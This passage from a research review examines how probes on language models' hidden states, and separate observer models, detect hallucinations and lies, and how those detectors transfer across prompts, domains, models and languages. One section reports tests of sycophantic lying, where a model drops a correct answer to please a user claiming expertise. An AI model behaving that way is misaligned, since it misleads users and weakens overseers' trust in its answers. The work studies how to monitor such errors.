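The signals transfer much better when only the wording around a question changes. Simhi and colleagues tested this with errors on questions that the model could answer correctly under a standard prompt, like the one about Greenland's national animal. They used four kinds of prompt to bring out such errors. One kind contained a request for truthful answers, another gave the user a persona, and a third resembled ordinary requests. The fourth described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test, and included deliberate typing mistakes.

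Different prompts caused different errors. For any two of the four kinds of prompt, 29% to 47% of the errors that appeared under either one appeared under both. Yet a linear probe trained on errors from one kind of prompt lost less than 5% when tested on another. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism causes the errors under all four. The test was otherwise easy, because the questions came from the same dataset and the probe always read the last token of a short answer. The experiment shows that the signal carries over to a different prompt, but that is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to summaries.

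### Why a probe can miss a negation

Dubanowska and colleagues also describe a failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024. Azaria and Mitchell's network could separate true statements from false ones, but its accuracy fell to chance on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The network may have learned to recognise sentences that are true and contain no negation. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that finds a direction without using labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values. The direction it found separated sentences with negations from those without.

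A probe can fail even if the hidden state encodes whether a statement is true. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state, $t$, is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Another, $c$, is 1 if the names in the statement belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 if they don't. The two coordinates always agree in statements without negation, so a regularised probe gives them equal weight and calculates $t + c$. "Rome is not the capital of France" is true, but its names don't belong together, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. "Paris is not the capital of France" is false and scores −1 + 1 = 0. The probe can't tell these statements apart, although a probe that used only $t$ could.

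Orgad and colleagues found that their probes often failed on a new kind of task. They and several other groups took such failures as evidence that models encode several separate notions of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to find it. They propose that a model has directions ranging from general to narrow, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. In the example, $t$ is general and $c$ is narrow, and nothing in the training data favors one over the other.

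### Where truth probes transfer and where they fail

To test this, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. "A triangle has three sides" is definitional, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is fictional. They trained a linear probe for each type on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B as it read the statements. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type it was trained on and also worked well on the other four.

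They also tested two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model answers a science question, then changes its answer when a user who claims expertise prefers a different one. In expectation-inverted lying, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. On both, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55. In the expectation-inverted test, the labels are reversed, so a probe that still tracked plain truth would score far below 0.5. A score near 0.5 suggests that the prompt disturbed the signal itself.

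A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists, but a sum of narrow directions can give the same result. Suppose true and false statements about geography have the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while those about ethics have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on geography uses only the first coordinate and gives every statement about ethics a score of 0. The direction (1, 1) separates true from false statements perfectly in both types, even though it is just the sum of two unrelated directions. A stronger test would leave one type out of the joint training and check whether the probe still works on it.

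Ying and colleagues also looked for a measure of similarity that predicts when a probe will transfer. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, trained on different datasets, they use the Mahalanobis cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, so the measure gives little weight to directions in which these states barely vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, which suggests that they disagree. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83.

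The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, another probe can do well there only by ranking the statements in much the same way. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained with labels from the new domain, so without those labels a developer can't use it to predict whether an old probe will work. The result does show that two probes can point in quite different directions and still detect the same thing, so a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate notions of truth.

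As with ITI, a direction that worked for detection was less useful for steering. When Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may encode truth along the general direction without relying much on it to choose an answer.

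Post-training also seems to change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. Developers may therefore need to retrain a probe after post-training.

These results concern statements the model reads and lies it tells, which differ from hallucinations. In the sycophancy test, the model had already given another answer before the user disagreed. A model that invents a birthday may have no better answer and no internal sign that the date is wrong, so a probe that transfers from statements about triangles to statements about Frodo may still miss the error.

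### Reading the answer with another model

A probe's weights refer to the coordinates of one model's hidden states at one layer. Those coordinates have no fixed counterpart in another model, whose hidden states may also have a different number of dimensions. A developer who switches models therefore can't reuse the probe. If a company keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders can't build a probe for it because they can't read its hidden states.

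Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use a separate model as an observer, so they don't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. The observer reads the document, the question and the finished response but generates no text. They average the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response's tokens, reduce the result to 512 numbers and apply a logistic probe. They trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public.

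Four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 on the test set. These scores pool all tasks and generators, but most of the performance remains when each is scored separately. The largest observer's AUROC averaged 0.859 across the three tasks and 0.857 across the six generators. Response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the largest observer's score only from 0.894 to 0.881.

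Rathmayr and colleagues also left each generator out of the training data in turn, which lowered performance by at most about 0.02. In one version, they kept the test documents out of training too, so the probe couldn't benefit from having seen other models' responses to them. However, all six generators date from 2023 and probably make similar kinds of mistakes.

Changing the dataset affected performance more than changing the generator. Without further training, the AUROC on HaluEval was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does have summaries, so this can't explain the low scores there. All these scores are still far better than those of the detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues transferred to SQuAD. The larger and more varied training set may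 have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) used observers for the harder task of finding the token where a false passage begins. Only 57 of the 11,914 tokens in their Mistral-7B test data were such starting points, so they preferred the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how many false alarms a detector raises as it catches more of the errors. Random guessing scores 0.005. A detector using the states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.242, while the same kind of detector using Mistral's own states scored 0.221.

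This small lead appeared only when the detector had a final component that enforces consistent labels, so that it can't label text as the continuation of a false passage that hasn't begun. Without that component, Mistral's own states scored higher, at 0.205 against 0.193 with one detector and 0.172 against 0.130 with a simpler one. With 57 starting points and one random seed, the results can't establish which model's states are better for detection, but they suggest that those of a much smaller model can work nearly as well.

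### What an observer can't detect

An observer's signal gives very little information about how the generator went wrong. Suppose two models write the same text, including the false claim that the chemist was born in Prague. One model never learned her birthplace, while the other learned it but failed to extract it. The observer computes the same hidden states for both texts and gives them the same score. It can only detect that the text conflicts with the document or with what the observer learned in training.

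The same limit may apply to probes on the generator's own states, because those states also reflect the words written so far. Researchers could measure how much these probes add to an observer's score, but Rathmayr and colleagues didn't include one.

The generator's states should have a clearer advantage in detecting factual hallucinations. In RAGTruth, any careful reader can check the response against the supplied document. An observer without a source could detect a wrong birthday only by knowing the right one or recognising that the claim is doubtful. The generator's own states could at least indicate that the name is unfamiliar to the model, and Ferrando and colleagues found features that do this.

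### Mapping one model's states onto another's

LOTUS, the detector by Sharma and colleagues, instead compresses each model's states to a common size. It uses nine middle layers. For each layer and coordinate, one summary records the highest value among the response's tokens. This gives a table $X$ with a row for each layer and a column for each coordinate. Two matrices then compress it:

$$G = U_L^\top X\, U_F$$

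$U_L$ combines the nine layers into five rows, and $U_F$ combines thousands of coordinates into 64 columns. LOTUS also compresses summaries of near-extreme values and of changes between layers this way. Each response becomes 896 numbers, whichever model wrote it, and a classifier of 200 decision trees uses them to label the response.

Having the same size doesn't give the numbers the same meaning, because the compression differs for each model. What one model stores in its fifth number, another may store in its twentieth with the opposite sign. Sharma and colleagues therefore fit a linear mapping from the new model's numbers $\phi_{\text{new}}$ to the old model's:

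$$\phi_{\text{old}} \approx W\phi_{\text{new}} + b$$

Fitting $W$ and $b$ requires running both models on the same prompts and responses, but it doesn't require labels for which responses are false. The table gives the AUROC on the new model.

| Old model → new model | Dataset | Detector trained on new model | Old detector with mapping | Old detector without mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
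| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | TyDiQA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | TyDiQA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

The mapping recovers most of the loss, leaving a gap of 0.018 to 0.060. This is good evidence that the two models' states contain similar information in different coordinates. But the old detector was trained on questions from the same dataset, so the experiment changed the model without changing the task. The two models are also about the same size.

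Fitting the mapping requires the old model to read the new model's answers, so the old model could serve as an observer instead. The mapping's advantage is that only the new model has to run once the fitting is done. The mapping also starts from the new model's own states, so it might preserve information that an observer can't get from the text, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Other languages

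Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) tested in *MultiHaluDet* whether hidden states also indicate false answers in French, Bangla and Amharic. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate questions and ready-made answers from HaluEval and TriviaQA. Their detector combines statistics from many layers with several classifiers. The table gives its AUROC with Mistral-7B and that of the best competing method.

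| Language | HaluEval | Best competitor | TriviaQA | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.813 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.692 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.623 | 0.758 | 0.541 |

The scores fall as the languages become rarer in training data. Alvi and colleagues think this is because the models know less in these languages, so their hidden states are less informative.

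It isn't clear how much of this is transfer between languages. The paper says the method needs no fine-tuning for each language, but doesn't plainly say whether the detector was trained only on English examples. If it was trained on every language, the table shows how strong the signal is in each one, but not whether a detector trained only on English would work in Amharic.

The near-perfect English scores also deserve suspicion. In the TriviaQA test, the true answers are the dataset's reference answers, while another model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the false ones. A detector could do well by learning to recognise Gemma's style. Translation might blur the difference in style between true and false answers, more in some languages than in others, which could also lower the scores. A much better test would use answers that Mistral itself wrote in Amharic, checked by Amharic speakers.

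### Mostly small, open models

Most of this evidence comes from small models with public weights. Simhi and colleagues used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Alvi and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. The largest model in these transfer studies is the 70-billion-parameter Llama used by Ying and colleagues. The newest is Google's small Gemma 4 E2B, which Gupta and Buscaldi used only as an observer.

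Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In Cherukuri and Varshney's tests, the two larger models showed the reverse of the pattern in the four smaller ones. Models also make different mistakes. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer. When at least one model got a question wrong, both did only 9% to 16% of the time. This is more than chance, since two models that each failed independently on 10% of questions would have an overlap of about 5% by the same measure. But the overlap is small enough that one model's errors are a poor substitute for another's as training data. Simhi and colleagues also found that a probe was better at detecting a model's hallucinations when trained on that model's own errors than when trained on a generic dataset.

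Stronger models are also harder to monitor because they make fewer errors. In RAGTruth, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contain unsupported content, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer still had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's responses. But at the default alarm threshold, its F1 score fell from 0.763 on the whole test set to about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the two models with hallucination rates near 10%. A developer would have to set a new threshold for such a model and accept either more false alarms or more missed errors.

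The laboratories could test the signals on their own strongest models, but the closest examples are limited. Anthropic tried its persona vectors on two small open models. Lindsey and colleagues studied one of Anthropic's own models, but it was an older one, and they traced individual prompts instead of measuring how often a detector is right. We therefore can't tell from these studies how well the signals work in the strongest models of 2026, many of which reason at length before they answer.
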